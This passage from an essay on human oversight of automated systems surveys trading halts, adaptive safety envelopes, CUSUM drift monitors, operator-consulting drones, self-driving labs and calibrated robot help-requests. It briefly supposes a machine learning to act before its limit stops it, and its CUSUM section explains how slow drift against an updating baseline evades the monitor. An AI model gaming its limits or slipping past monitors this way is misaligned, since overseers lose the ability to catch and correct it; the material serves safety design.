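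Studies reach different conclusions about whether trading halts are worth having. Chen and colleagues conclude that circuit breakers can leave investors better or worse off, depending on whether people trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally. In a simulated market, *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that a circuit breaker could limit a fall caused by mistaken orders. This makes sense, because a pause gives people time to find and cancel the orders. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that China's halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

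### What carries over to machines

Traders rush towards a limit only if they know where it is, would lose something if it stopped them, and can move prices by acting early. A geofence that keeps a drone away from a mountain creates no such rush, because the mountain can't react to it. But people affected by a machine's limit may respond to it. Drivers who learn that an automated car always keeps a long gap may cut into that gap, and someone running propaganda bots may keep their activity just below the level that triggers a review. The machine might also learn to act before its limit stops it, which would make premise 6 false.

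Chen, Petukhov and Wang warn that data from before a limit existed can severely understate how often it will take effect, so designers who rely on such data may set it too tight. This applies wherever people change their behavior in response to a limit. Suppose a hospital's records show that beds block a corridor twice a day. Once staff discover that the delivery robot waits when its way is blocked, they may leave beds there more often, and the porter will get more calls than expected from the records.

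Hui Chen, one of the economists, told MIT Sloan that a threshold should depend on how much the market normally varies. China's 5% limit was tighter than the American one, although its market was more volatile. He also thinks that price alone is a poor trigger and that regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading. When the US market halted four times in March 2020, he saw no obvious signs of disorder as prices neared the limit. The hospital robot has the same problem if it calls the porter whenever someone comes within a metre, because that is normal at visiting time. A lack of progress along the corridor would be better evidence of trouble.

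The robot has the advantage that a help request can keep it waiting until a person has looked at the cause of the problem. China's first-level halt ended after 15 minutes whether or not anyone had found out why prices were falling.

### The dynamic safety envelope

Manheim proposes limits that people revise as conditions change, rather than a fixed heuristic. In his example, software that bans propaganda bots makes individual bans on its own, but only within limits, which might specify the types of account it may suspend without human review. A designer could add a cap of, say, 200 bans an hour.

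A monitor tracks the overall pattern of bot behaviour instead of evaluating each ban. When the pattern shifts and the software stops for review, reviewers can let it resume, keep the suspicious data out of its training, or change the limits.

A ban has to happen within seconds to stop a message spreading, but people can take longer to revise the limits because these depend on what propaganda campaigns generally look like, which may stay much the same for weeks. The software can make thousands of decisions under one set of limits while people consider whether to change them. If conditions change faster than people can revise the limits, the design offers only the automatic stop, much like a circuit breaker.

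Manheim suggests that automated systems might eventually learn, with human help, to approximate the safe envelope for a given situation. He claims only that this could make systems marginally safer, without a proof or even a high probability of safety. People would still have to agree on how much safety they want and how cautious the limits should be. The paper includes no experiment, and its only detail about how the monitor would work is a mention of change-point detection, a family of statistical methods for finding when the pattern in a stream of data changes.

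### Detecting a change with a running total

One well-established method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of course slides, explains how it accumulates small pieces of evidence. Suppose the ban software takes a reading every hour, such as the average number of messages per suspected bot. Engineers know the normal mean and standard deviation of these readings. They subtract the mean from each new reading and divide by the standard deviation, which gives a standardised value *z*. The monitor then updates a running total:

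*C*ₙ = max(0, *C*ₙ₋₁ + *z*ₙ − *k*)

Here *k* is the *allowance*, which the monitor subtracts at each step so that ordinary variation does not build up. If the total would fall below zero, the monitor sets it to zero. If the total exceeds a threshold *h*, the monitor raises an alarm. A second total, with the sign of *z* reversed, detects downward shifts, and the two together form a two-sided chart.

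With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, suppose the next seven readings are 1.2, 0.4, 2.1, 1.6, 0.9, 1.8 and 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. The running total is then 0.7, 0.6, 2.2, 3.3, 3.7, 5.0 and 5.8, and the alarm sounds on the seventh reading. A simpler monitor that sounds an alarm only when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the mean would have stayed silent, because the highest reading was 2.1.

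The reviewer can also use the CUSUM to estimate when the change began, which Bourazas puts at the first reading after the total was last at zero. For the ban software, this estimate indicates which data to leave out of training. In the example, that would be everything from the first of the seven readings onward.

JMP, a maker of statistical software, compares the two monitors by the average number of readings before an alarm, shown below. In the top row, nothing has changed, so every alarm is false.

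| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | One reading beyond three standard deviations | CUSUM, allowance 0.5, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With hourly readings, the CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 19 days and detects a shift of one standard deviation in about ten hours. Detection takes that long because each reading after such a shift adds an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the total, which has to reach 5 to trigger an alarm.

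Lowering the threshold to 4 brings the alarm sooner but causes more false alarms. Bourazas gives an approximation that, for a two-sided chart with an allowance of 0.5, reduces to *e*ᵇ − *b* − 1 readings between false alarms, where *b* = *h* + 1.166. A threshold of 4 gives about 169 readings between false alarms, or one false alarm a week, and a delay of about 8.3 readings for the same shift. A threshold of 6 gives about 1,290 readings between false alarms and a delay of about 12.3. Raising the threshold therefore increases the time between false alarms exponentially but the delay only linearly, which is worthwhile if a few extra hours of delay do no great harm.

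Delays may do harm, because the software keeps acting until the alarm. At 200 bans an hour, a ten-hour delay means about 2,000 bans under the wrong conditions. Taking a reading every minute could shorten the delay to ten minutes, but false alarms would then come about every eight hours instead of every 19 days. The cap on bans limits the damage before anyone knows of a problem, which the monitor cannot do.

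These figures also assume that each reading is independent of the last, which is rarely true of online activity. In one of Bourazas's examples, a chart that should run for 200 readings between false alarms runs for only 38 when each reading retains half of the previous one's deviation. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from earlier ones and apply the CUSUM to the prediction errors.

### The problem of slow drift

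A small lasting shift is much harder to detect than a large one. A shift of 0.25 standard deviations is less than the allowance, so on average the total still falls back towards zero, and an alarm depends on a run of high readings. The alarm takes 139 readings on average, or nearly six days for the ban software. Engineers can choose a smaller allowance to detect small shifts sooner, but the chart then reacts more slowly to large ones. Bourazas gives half the target shift as the best allowance.

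Suppose an attacker changes the bots' behaviour gradually, by 0.01 standard deviations an hour. Ignoring random variation, the average reading takes 50 hours to exceed the allowance, and the total takes about 32 more hours to reach 5. The alarm therefore comes after about 82 hours, when the behaviour has moved by 0.82 standard deviations. Changing the behaviour gradually delays the alarm by about three days but does not prevent it.

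The monitor may never detect the drift if the software keeps updating its baseline. Suppose it compares each reading with the average of the previous 20. The drift then makes each reading only about 0.1 standard deviations higher than that average, far below the allowance, however long the attack continues. An attacker who moved slowly enough could therefore shift the system to any level without triggering more than chance alarms.

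Limits that adapt have to follow real changes in the world but not changes made by an attacker, and the CUSUM formula doesn't distinguish between the two. A sensible precaution would be to run one monitor against recent data and another against a fixed record from a period that people have checked, and to let only a person replace that record. Reviews would have to happen on a schedule as well as after alarms, since slow drift may not set off an alarm.

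### Drones that consult their operators

Cleland-Huang and colleagues combine fixed limits with rules about when the drones should ask a human. Their drones search for missing people and use a large language model, an AI system that generates text, to interpret possible clues such as a dropped backpack. The model can be unreliable. When told that a missing cyclist rode a red bike, it once classified a damaged blue bike as irrelevant and once as a clue. The limits on altitude, range, geofence and battery therefore apply whatever the model recommends.

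Within those limits, the drones' freedom depends on the probability that the system assigns to each of five search strategies. In one example, searching the region around the person's last known position has a probability of 65%. The drones may continue with that strategy or return to it on their own, but need an operator's approval to abandon it. In another, four strategies have probabilities between 21% and 23%, and the fifth has 12%. The drones may switch among the first four if they notify the operator, but need approval to switch to the fifth.

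When a drone finds a clue, the system multiplies the probability of the strategy the clue supports by a factor, then rescales the probabilities of all five strategies to add up to one. For a child's red hat floating in a lake, the factor is 1.8. If a search of the water had started at 12%, it would rise to about 20%, while the region search would fall from 65% to about 59%. Even after such a strong clue, the drones would still have to ask before changing strategy.

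The drones have more freedom when no strategy stands out than when one clearly leads. This is reasonable, even if one expects uncertainty to make a machine ask for help, because choosing among four nearly equal strategies risks little, while abandoning a clear favourite could waste the search. A two-minute detour to inspect a red object needs no approval, but an expensive one goes into a queue for people or the swarm's central planner to consider. The system also refers a plan to the operator when its software modules for safety, ethics and regulation give conflicting assessments.

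The team tested the design in a simulator with seven profiles of missing people, 20 clues and three locations. In the mission they describe in detail, seven drones looked for a girl near a lake in the Rocky Mountains. After one found her hat, the system asked to switch to a water search, an operator agreed, and a drone found her by the shore. The simulator left out take-off and collision avoidance, and the team set many of the probabilities by judgement. The team had not yet compared the system with an ordinary grid search. They planned a field deployment for autumn 2025. The tests show that the rules can work together, but not that they set the right limits.

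### Laboratories that simulate before they act

*Safe-SDL* (2026) applies similar ideas to laboratories where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. It expresses the laboratory's design domain as a list of inequalities covering temperature, pressure, chemical compatibility and the order of steps. A safety filter like the one described in the previous section corrects commands that would take the laboratory outside the safe set.

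The system also runs each robot action through a sequence borrowed from databases. It records the request, locks the equipment so that no other process can use it, simulates the operation, checks the simulation against the limits, carries out the action, and confirms the result with sensors. If the check fails, the system does not carry out the action. In the paper's example, an AI planner proposes adding a catalyst to a reactor all at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, so the system rejects the command and prompts the planner to try again. The planner then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes.

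No human takes part in that exchange, but people are involved when the laboratory gains or loses autonomy. *Safe-SDL* proposes six levels, from manual control to full autonomy. A system may work alone within a strict design domain only after a record of operations without incident, typically hundreds of them. It loses this permission automatically after an incident or a broken limit, and regains it once people have found the cause and checked the correction. Operations may also become more restricted if the simulation begins to diverge from the sensor readings.

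This makes the envelope depend on evidence, which seems right, but a few hundred operations is a weak test for serious accidents. After 300 independent operations without a serious accident, a standard calculation shows with 95% confidence only that the true accident rate is below about 1 in 100. At that rate, a laboratory that runs 50 operations a day could still have a serious accident every two days on average.

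The paper supports the framework with case studies of existing systems and with other groups' safety benchmarks, on which AI models often failed to recognise hazards. This is good evidence that AI planners need external limits, but it does not measure how many accidents the framework's limits would prevent. One case study shows how the limits could fail. An automated chemistry system made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. Its mass spectrometer could not distinguish the two, so the system continued to the next steps and ended with a mixture. The result was a failed experiment, but a limit on chemical compatibility would not work if the laboratory had the wrong chemical on record.

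### Restricting a vehicle's domain as it drives

A vehicle can narrow its design domain while driving. For example, an automated car might detect heavy traffic and disable automatic lane changes while continuing to steer within its lane. Heyn lists proposals that define the domain partly by requirements for monitoring during operation or by the system's own capabilities. Under these definitions, a fault in the car could shrink its domain, just as a change in the weather could.

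Sometimes the car can calculate the new limit. The stopping formula from the previous section, √(2*bd*), gives a limit of about 28 m/s for a car that brakes at 4 m/s² and can see 100 m ahead, ignoring its response time. If fog cuts its view to 25 m, the limit falls to about 14 m/s. No person needs to approve the change, because the braking rate is known and the car can measure how far it sees. Koopman and colleagues' proposal to divide the road into many small regions for following distances works the same way and uses similar calculations.

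A person becomes useful when the car cannot calculate the consequences of a change. Suppose police have closed a road and are directing traffic across a field. The car could stop and ask whether it may leave its mapped area, and the answer might apply to every car in the fleet until the road reopened. That would be close to Manheim's idea that a person can take time over one decision that sets the limits for many fast decisions by machines.

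### Who should set the limits

Manheim points out that whoever controls a machine need not control its safety envelope. An industry consortium or a government regulator could set the limits instead. The choice matters because each party has different knowledge and incentives.

The maker knows how well the machine's brakes and sensors work, but sells more machines if the limits are loose. The operator knows the site, but has to pay for every interruption. An industry body can pool experience that no single company has, and *Safe-SDL* recommends that laboratories share anonymised records of incidents and near misses. But the body's members may prefer a standard they all already meet. A regulator is more independent but may know too little. Chen told MIT Sloan that regulators designed circuit breakers largely by "intuition and trial and error", and Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter still call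 these rules "ill-understood and understudied" in *Circuit breakers and market runs* (2024).

For automated road vehicles, regulators already set some limits and makers set others. UN Regulation No 157, on automated lane keeping, sets outer limits, and each system has its own operating conditions within them. Under a UN framework document for automated vehicles, makers should document at least the road types, area, speed range and environmental conditions for which they designed the vehicle. Mobileye wants regulators to choose the braking values in its driving rules, which fits this arrangement.

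The drone system shows why authority matters as well as knowledge. In one example, it asks the operator for permission to enter prohibited airspace and advises seeking immediate authorisation. The operator may be right that a child's life justifies the flight, but has no authority to open the airspace. A request about the limit itself has to go to someone entitled to change it, who may not be the person on call.

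Limits should probably be easier to tighten than to loosen. A porter who sees a wet floor should be able to close a corridor to the delivery robot at once, and the robot should be able to slow itself down when a sensor fails. The porter alone might be allowed to reopen the corridor, but raising the robot's top speed should require someone who understands its brakes and does not gain from faster deliveries. Limits can also become too tight, as China's regulator discovered, so an emergency restriction should expire after a set time unless someone renews it.

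## How a machine tells that it is uncertain

A bed blocking the corridor is an easy trigger for the delivery robot because its sensors detect the obstruction directly. Many mistakes produce no such reading. A robot may move just as smoothly when it picks up the wrong medicine as when it picks up the right one. The running totals in the previous section can show that a whole stream of data has shifted, but not whether a single decision is wrong. For premise 2 to hold, the machine's software has to estimate, for each decision, whether the machine is about to make a mistake while there is still time to stop.

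### Unclear orders, strange places and weak skills

Sometimes the instruction is ambiguous. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The robot may see and grip perfectly well but not know which bowl the person means, which the person can tell it in two words.

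A machine may be uncertain because a situation is unfamiliar. *Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020) describes software that used camera images from a robot searching an office building for people. The software turned each image into a list of numbers and measured its distance from the nearest stored image. If the distance was too large, it asked a human whether it was competent there. In the corridors, the human said yes, because people stood upright in plain view. When the robot entered a laboratory, the software found no close match and asked again. The human said no, because desks and chairs hid the people. On a second trip, the software recognised both places and retrieved the human's answers.

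Sometimes the order is clear, but the robot is about to fail at carrying it out. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a demonstration in which a robot arm had to put a mushroom on a plate, but the gripper was going to miss the mushroom and hit the table.

The difference affects both when a robot should ask for help and what answer would be useful. A robot can check an instruction for ambiguity before it moves, but it may have to detect a bad grasp while its arm is in motion. Telling it again which object to pick up won't improve its aim. An unfamiliar place is only a warning, since the robot may manage well there. That is why the software in the office building asked about its competence instead of assuming it would fail.

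### How KnowNo decides to ask

A large language model can plan a robot's next step and attach a confidence to it, but the confidence is often high when the plan is wrong. KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues developed at Princeton and Google DeepMind, uses a statistical method called *conformal prediction* to work with these unreliable numbers. Engineers look at past cases to see how low the model's confidence in the right answer sometimes is, and they set the trigger for asking a human for help accordingly.

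The language model receives a description of the scene, the person's instruction and some examples. It writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The program then asks the model to choose a letter and reads off the probability the model gives each one. The multiple-choice format makes the options comparable, because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length.

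Before the robot starts work, engineers collect calibration cases, in which a person has marked the right option. The score of each case is one minus the model's confidence in that option, so a high score means that the model had little confidence in the right option. With *N* cases and a tolerated error rate of *ε*, the engineers sort the scores from smallest to largest and set *q* to the score at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. In a new case, the *prediction set* contains every option with a confidence of at least 1 − *q*. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person for help.

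Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and the tolerated error rate is 10%. Then 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the engineers take the 18th smallest score. If that is 0.62, every option with a confidence of at least 0.38 stays in the set. Here are three cases in which the person means the plastic bowl:

| Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Other options together | What remains | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
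| 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.06 | plastic | acts correctly |
| 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.11 | plastic and metal | asks which bowl |
| 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.05 | metal | heats the metal bowl without asking |

The robot cannot distinguish the last case from the first, because in both the model gives one option far more confidence than the rest. If no option reached 0.38, the set would be empty and the robot would ask for help.

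If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, the set contains the right option at least 90% of the time, however poor the model's confidences are. This is because the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those places, the score is no higher than *q*, so the right option stays in the set.

Tasks with several steps need an adjustment. If three independent decisions are each right 90% of the time, all three are right only 73% of the time. A robot's decisions also aren't independent, because each one changes what it sees next. KnowNo therefore scores each calibration run by its worst step, the one where the model had least confidence in the right option, so that the threshold applies to complete runs.

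### KnowNo on real robots

In one hardware test in 2023, a robot arm sorted three toy foods per trial for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets. The language model received only some of these preferences. Ren and colleagues set a target success rate of 75%. Over 50 trials, the robot completed 74% of the tasks, against 38% when it always took the model's top-ranked option. But it needed help in 92% of the trials and at 58% of the steps.

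In another test, a mobile robot in an office kitchen had to interpret spoken or written requests. In one, a person mentioned an apple and a bottle of water, said that "it" was rotten, and asked the robot to dispose of it. The robot asked for help in 67% of the trials and completed 76% of the tasks, compared with 51% without help.

These are large gains, though a robot that asks for help in nine trials out of ten is doing little on its own. The researchers made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so the help rates are a poor guide to how often a robot would ask in ordinary work. The rates also depend on the language model, which was Google's PaLM 2. When the team substituted GPT-3.5, a weaker model that was biased towards the letters D and E, KnowNo still met its target for correct plans in the kitchen, but the help rate rose to 86%. A better model should allow the robot to ask less often.

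Calibration also means the machine asks for help less often. A simpler rule ranks the options and adds them to the set in order until their combined confidence reaches a chosen total. When that rule was tuned to give the same share of correct plans in the kitchen, the machine asked for help in 81% of the trials, compared with 67% with calibration.

In the kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of the trials, meeting the target of 85%, but completed the task in 76% because it failed to carry out some of its correct plans. KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of a step and assumes that the robot can perform it.

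### What the guarantee requires

The ranking argument works only if new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Suppose engineers calibrate the hospital robot on requests from weekday staff, but agency nurses who work at weekends use different names for the same wards. The 90% figure then no longer applies, and the engineers cannot tell this from the calculation.

The robot must also perceive the scene correctly, since KnowNo's language model works from a text description. If the object detector labels the metal bowl as plastic, the model may reason soundly from that description and be certain, but still be wrong. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) applies prediction sets to the image itself. The set contains the regions that might show the object the person means, and the robot checks them until it has identified the right one. In a variant, the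 robot judges each region separately and asks only about the unclear ones. This method covers uncertainty about which object the person means, but the calibration cases must still resemble the scenes the robot will encounter.

The guarantee also depends on reliable human answers. Ren and colleagues assume that the person picks the right option whenever the robot offers it, and supplies the missing action if the right answer is E. The guarantee no longer holds if, for example, a busy porter just taps the first button on the screen.

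Finally, the guarantee covers only the average over all cases. If 5% of the hospital robot's requests concern the isolation ward, the robot could get every one of them wrong and still meet a 90% target, as long as it did well elsewhere. The average also mixes cases in which the robot asked with cases in which it acted alone. In the kitchen, the guarantee allowed 15 wrong plans in 100 trials, and the robot acted alone in about 33. If all the permitted errors fell among those 33, nearly half of its unaided choices would have been wrong. The true share was probably lower, because some errors arise when the robot asks but leaves the right option off its list. But premise 2 is about what the machine does when it doesn't ask, and KnowNo gives no separate guarantee for that.

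The threshold also depends on which calibration cases happen to be drawn. With only 19 cases, about one set in ten would produce a threshold that keeps the right option less than 81% of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a slightly stricter threshold, so that the target holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. Labelling 400 cases took an hour and a half for single decisions and about four hours for tasks with several steps.

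### Robots that have no list of options

Many newer robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) explains why KnowNo does not carry over to these robots. The network produces a long sequence of fine motor commands instead of choosing from a handful of plans. Its errors often build up gradually, as when a gripper drifts off course, so there may be no single moment when the robot picks the wrong option.

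These robots need a failure detector because they succeed on 80 to 90% of familiar tasks but only 30 to 60% of new ones, according to *SAFE* (2025). The paper describes a detector, also called SAFE, that reads the network's internal activity. When the researchers plotted this activity for many runs, failing runs from different tasks gathered in one region. In one example, the activity moved into that region only after the robot dropped a pot. A small second network learns from successful and failed runs to turn the activity into a failure score. If the score crosses a threshold that varies over the course of the task, the robot can stop or a person can take over.

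The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%. The better version of the detector averaged 78% across four simulated set-ups on tasks it had not trained on, which is useful but far from dependable. In two of the set-ups, the researchers could also test measures based on the network's own confidence in its commands. The best of these averaged 62%, against 77% for the detector in the same two set-ups.

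Karli and colleagues made better use of the confidence signals. The robot's network generates its commands as a string of small units, and their program records several measures of uncertainty for each unit. A small classifier then uses the whole pattern to determine whether to request help. In one version, they trained the classifier on runs in which an expert had marked every step where the robot's action did not advance the task. This version requested help at 47% of the steps in failed runs and about 5% in successful ones. A conformal threshold on a single measure of uncertainty requested help at 12% and 3% of steps, respectively.

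A run lasted about 15 steps, so even the 5% rate meant 0.7 needless calls per successful run. Training the classifier only on whether each run had succeeded cut this to 0.12, but the classifier then called for help at only about 10% of the steps in failed runs, and its first call came later. Engineers can therefore reduce false alarms if they accept later or fewer real ones, much like raising the threshold of a running total.

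### Warning before the failure

A machine that stops to ask for help needs an alarm that comes before it fails. Podolinsky and colleagues argue that earlier tests were too loose, since a detector could score well by recognising failures that had already happened. They marked the moment of failure in each run and counted only alarms raised by then. They also cut each failed run at the failure before training their detector on it, so that it would learn what leads up to a mistake instead of what one looks like afterwards. They used an AI model to mark the failures from videos, which is cheap but leaves some doubt about the exact times.

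The detector takes 0.12 milliseconds per step on a graphics processor, while each simulated step lasts 400 milliseconds, so it is fast enough to check every step. The robot pauses when the alarm sounds and, if it can wait where it is, doesn't need an answer within half a second. In the mushroom demonstration, an automated helper used the pause to shift the gripper's path, and the robot then completed the task by itself. A person could make the same correction. The detector also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress, which could help decide whether the robot should retry, stop or hand over control.

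Its accuracy is modest on unfamiliar tasks, where it matters most. Podolinsky and colleagues averaged the share of failures detected in time over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. On this measure, random alarms would score 20% at most. In a large simulated benchmark, their detector scored 68% on familiar tasks and 39% when the test involved a kind of skill missing from its training, such as pushing a button. On a real robot, it scored 48% on familiar tasks and 26% on a new one, only slightly better than chance. The long short-term memory version of *SAFE*, the strongest competitor that learns from data, scored 25% on the new task.

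As a robot improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the calls for help. Suppose a detector catches 60% of failures in time and raises a false alarm in 15% of successful tasks. If the robot fails at half of 1,000 tasks, the detector makes 300 justified calls and 75 needless ones, so 80% of its calls are justified. If the robot fails at only 100 tasks, the same detector makes 60 justified calls and 135 needless ones, so 31% are justified. The person on call would then have good reason to expect any given call to be a false alarm.

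Combining detectors still involves this trade-off. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two detectors does, which catches failures that one of them would miss. But if each detector raises false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the pair may do so in up to 10%.

### Telling a vague request from a missing skill

A single failure score does not show what sort of help the robot needs. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends KnowNo's multiple-choice method to cover unclear orders and inadequate skills. Before moving, the robot generates ten possible movements. A world model predicts where each would lead, and a second AI model describes the predicted outcomes in words. These descriptions and "none of the above" become the options, and conformal prediction removes the implausible ones.

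If one movement remains in the prediction set, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take the controls and correct its movement.

For example, someone may ask the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of "my dominant hand". If the robot's ten possible movements include both holes, it can ask which one the person means. If all ten end at the right-hand hole and the person is left-handed, the robot needs a demonstration. By default, the AI model tended to pick the right-hand hole. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it first list what the person might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then judge the options under each one. Having the model reason step by step worked less well, because it found ambiguity almost everywhere and asked for clarification nearly every time.

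When a real robot arm sorted cups into bins, human corrections took up 6% of the steps in an average run, compared with 10% when a person watched and intervened at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its control software disagreed. When the arm inserted blocks, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. Disagreement is a poor trigger because there are many good ways to pick up a cup, so the copies can produce different movements even when none of them is going to fail.

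The comparison slightly favours the new method because it counts a spoken question as only one step of human effort. A more serious limitation is that the researchers drew their 40 test cases from the same source as their 80 calibration cases. The method also assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are accurate. If the world model wrongly predicts that a block will slide into its hole, the robot can be confident in a movement that will fail.

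### Calibration when conditions change

Robots rarely stay in the conditions in which engineers calibrated them. Even successful learning changes those conditions, because a robot that has learned from corrections moves differently. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after each round of learning. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes two broader kinds of remedy, one that reweights the old calibration cases and one that adjusts the decision rule as results come in.

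Reweighting suits a change that engineers can describe. Suppose 10% of the hospital robot's calibration cases come from night shifts, but the hospital now uses the robot equally by day and night. Engineers can count each night case five times and each day case about 0.56 times, then choose the threshold from the weighted scores. This works only if they have enough night cases and can estimate how much more common such cases have become. That estimate is hard to make when a case consists of images and movements.

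A robot can adjust its rule during use without anyone describing what has changed. With a 10% error target, it might lower its confidence threshold by 0.009 whenever the right option was missing from its prediction set and raise it by 0.001 whenever the option was there. The threshold then settles only when the right option is missing in one case in ten. But somebody has to tell the robot when the option was missing. When it asks for help, it learns the right answer, but when it delivers the wrong box without asking, it may not find out until much later. The adjustment would then rely mostly on cases where the robot was already uncertain.

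Podolinsky and colleagues tested how far a calibration transfers without adjustment. Detectors such as *FailureSpot* (2026) set their thresholds using successful runs of familiar tasks, which controls false alarms but does not guarantee a limit on missed failures. The newer method searches for a threshold that both limits false alarms and achieves a minimum rate of timely detection. If the data do not support such a threshold, the method returns none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test runs, depending on the targets.

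When the newer method returned a threshold, both targets held on familiar tasks every time. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86% of the runs and the detection target in 57 to 90%. An older method that always returns a threshold met its false-alarm limit on new tasks in at most 21% of runs. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the newer method skipped the runs it could not certify, and 14 runs is a small sample. Declining to give a threshold is still useful, because engineers learn before the robot starts work that they can't rely on its requests for help at the rates they want.

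### What a detector has never seen

These results are relevant to the main objection to premise 2, which is that a detector learns from the past and so seems least trustworthy in the new situations where people most want it.

Any detector divides all possible sensor readings into those that set off an alarm and those that do not. To be usable, it must stay quiet in most familiar cases, say 95% of them. But a new hazard may produce only readings that do not set off the alarm, in which case the detector will miss it every time. For example, a freshly waxed floor may look exactly like a dry one to a robot's camera. Calibration does not prevent this, because no calibration case contains the new hazard. Without assumptions about what new hazards look like, no detector can be guaranteed to do better on every possible new hazard than an alarm that goes off at random 5% of the time.

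Extra sensors can reveal some hazards, but each robot has its own blind spots. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot with no sense of smell can't tell whether milk has gone off before serving it. Analyzing the robot's confidence won't supply the missing information.

Sinha and colleagues raise a further difficulty for robots built on large AI models. A traditional *out-of-distribution* detector warns that an input is unlike the training data, but they ask what would count as out of distribution for a model that has learned from the internet. Such a model has probably processed pictures of operating theatres, flooded kitchens and almost anything else a robot might meet, but that doesn't mean a robot using it can work safely in an operating theatre. Engineers usually have no access to the training data, so they can't check what it contained. One classical remedy, training several copies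 of a model and watching for disagreement, costs too much at this scale.

A detector only has to catch errors that matter to the task, not recognise everything new, which is roughly what Sinha and colleagues mean when they call for "task-relevance". A delivery robot that has never seen a Christmas tree can drive past one without asking for help. *SAFE* also argues against treating every unseen situation as a failure, since a general-purpose robot meets them all the time. Its results support this. RND, a detector of unfamiliar states, fell from 75% on familiar tasks to 66% on new ones, while the better *SAFE* detector fell only from 81% to 78%.

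Igbinedion and Karaman (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, trained a program to decide when a navigating robot should request human steering, rewarding it for reaching the destination and penalizing it for asking. It learned to ask where help was likely to get the robot to its goal, whether or not the place looked unusual. In simulated buildings that were new to the robot, success rose from 52% to 91%, with a simulated expert steering for 30% of the actions. Doubling the penalty cut the expert's share to 13% and success to 62%. In a simulation of a different building, with a real person helping, success rose from under 10% to 93%. But a robot that nearly always fails on its own will benefit from help at almost any moment, so this result is weaker evidence that the program chose well when to ask.

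The reply therefore only partly answers the objection. A detector can work on new tasks when the robot fails at them in familiar ways. For example, missing a mushroom looks much like missing a cup. But the real-robot results of Podolinsky and colleagues, which come from only eight tasks, suggest that failures on new tasks often look different.

"Errors that matter" also has to include more than failed tasks. Most of these detectors learn from runs labelled as successes or failures at the task. By that standard, a robot that serves peanuts to an allergic guest has succeeded at its task. Engineers could label such runs as failures only if they had already thought of the hazard.

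A robot with a narrow job depends less on its detector in new conditions, because it asks about anything outside its list of permitted wards, tasks and objects, however confident its software is. Burghouts and colleagues' robot did something similar when it asked on entering the laboratory. The hospital robot could treat a new wing the same way, waiting at the door until someone had approved the wing and engineers had collected enough cases there to recalibrate its triggers. It would ask more often at first, sometimes unnecessarily. But a list of approved wards still works when the software is confidently wrong, provided the robot knows which ward it is in.

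## Whether stopping is safe

When the delivery robot's trigger works and the robot stops, premise 3 holds only if the robot can then wait for an answer without adding to the danger. That depends on where it stops and what is happening there. The robot is in a safe state beside a corridor wall, but not in front of the operating theatre doors.

Road-vehicle standards use the term *minimal risk condition*, which SAE J3016 describes as a stable, stopped condition that a vehicle reaches to reduce the risk of a crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, and that safety is outside J3016's stated scope. The definition also covers only crash risk, so a car stopped across the exit of a fire station can satisfy it.

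A machine in trouble can stop at once, go somewhere better and stop there, or continue in a reduced mode. Cruise, a robotaxi company, used all three. A filing by Cruise (2024) lists five "degraded states" for faults in its cars. With a harmless fault, the car finished its shift. With a tolerable one, it completed the trip under stricter limits and went back for repair. If a fault threatened its ability to drive, it pulled over. If it lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually and avoided places such as intersections. If it lost the whole system, it stopped quickly in its lane.

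This order is sensible, but it gives the car with the worst fault the least choice about where to stop. That car is therefore the most likely to stop somewhere dangerous and the least able to move away.

### What a pause costs

A warehouse arm is about the easiest machine to pause, since a stop usually delays work by only a few minutes. Its engineers still have to decide what the arm should do when it stops. An arm that cuts all its power may sag or drop its load, and one that freezes while gripping somebody's hand keeps the hand trapped.

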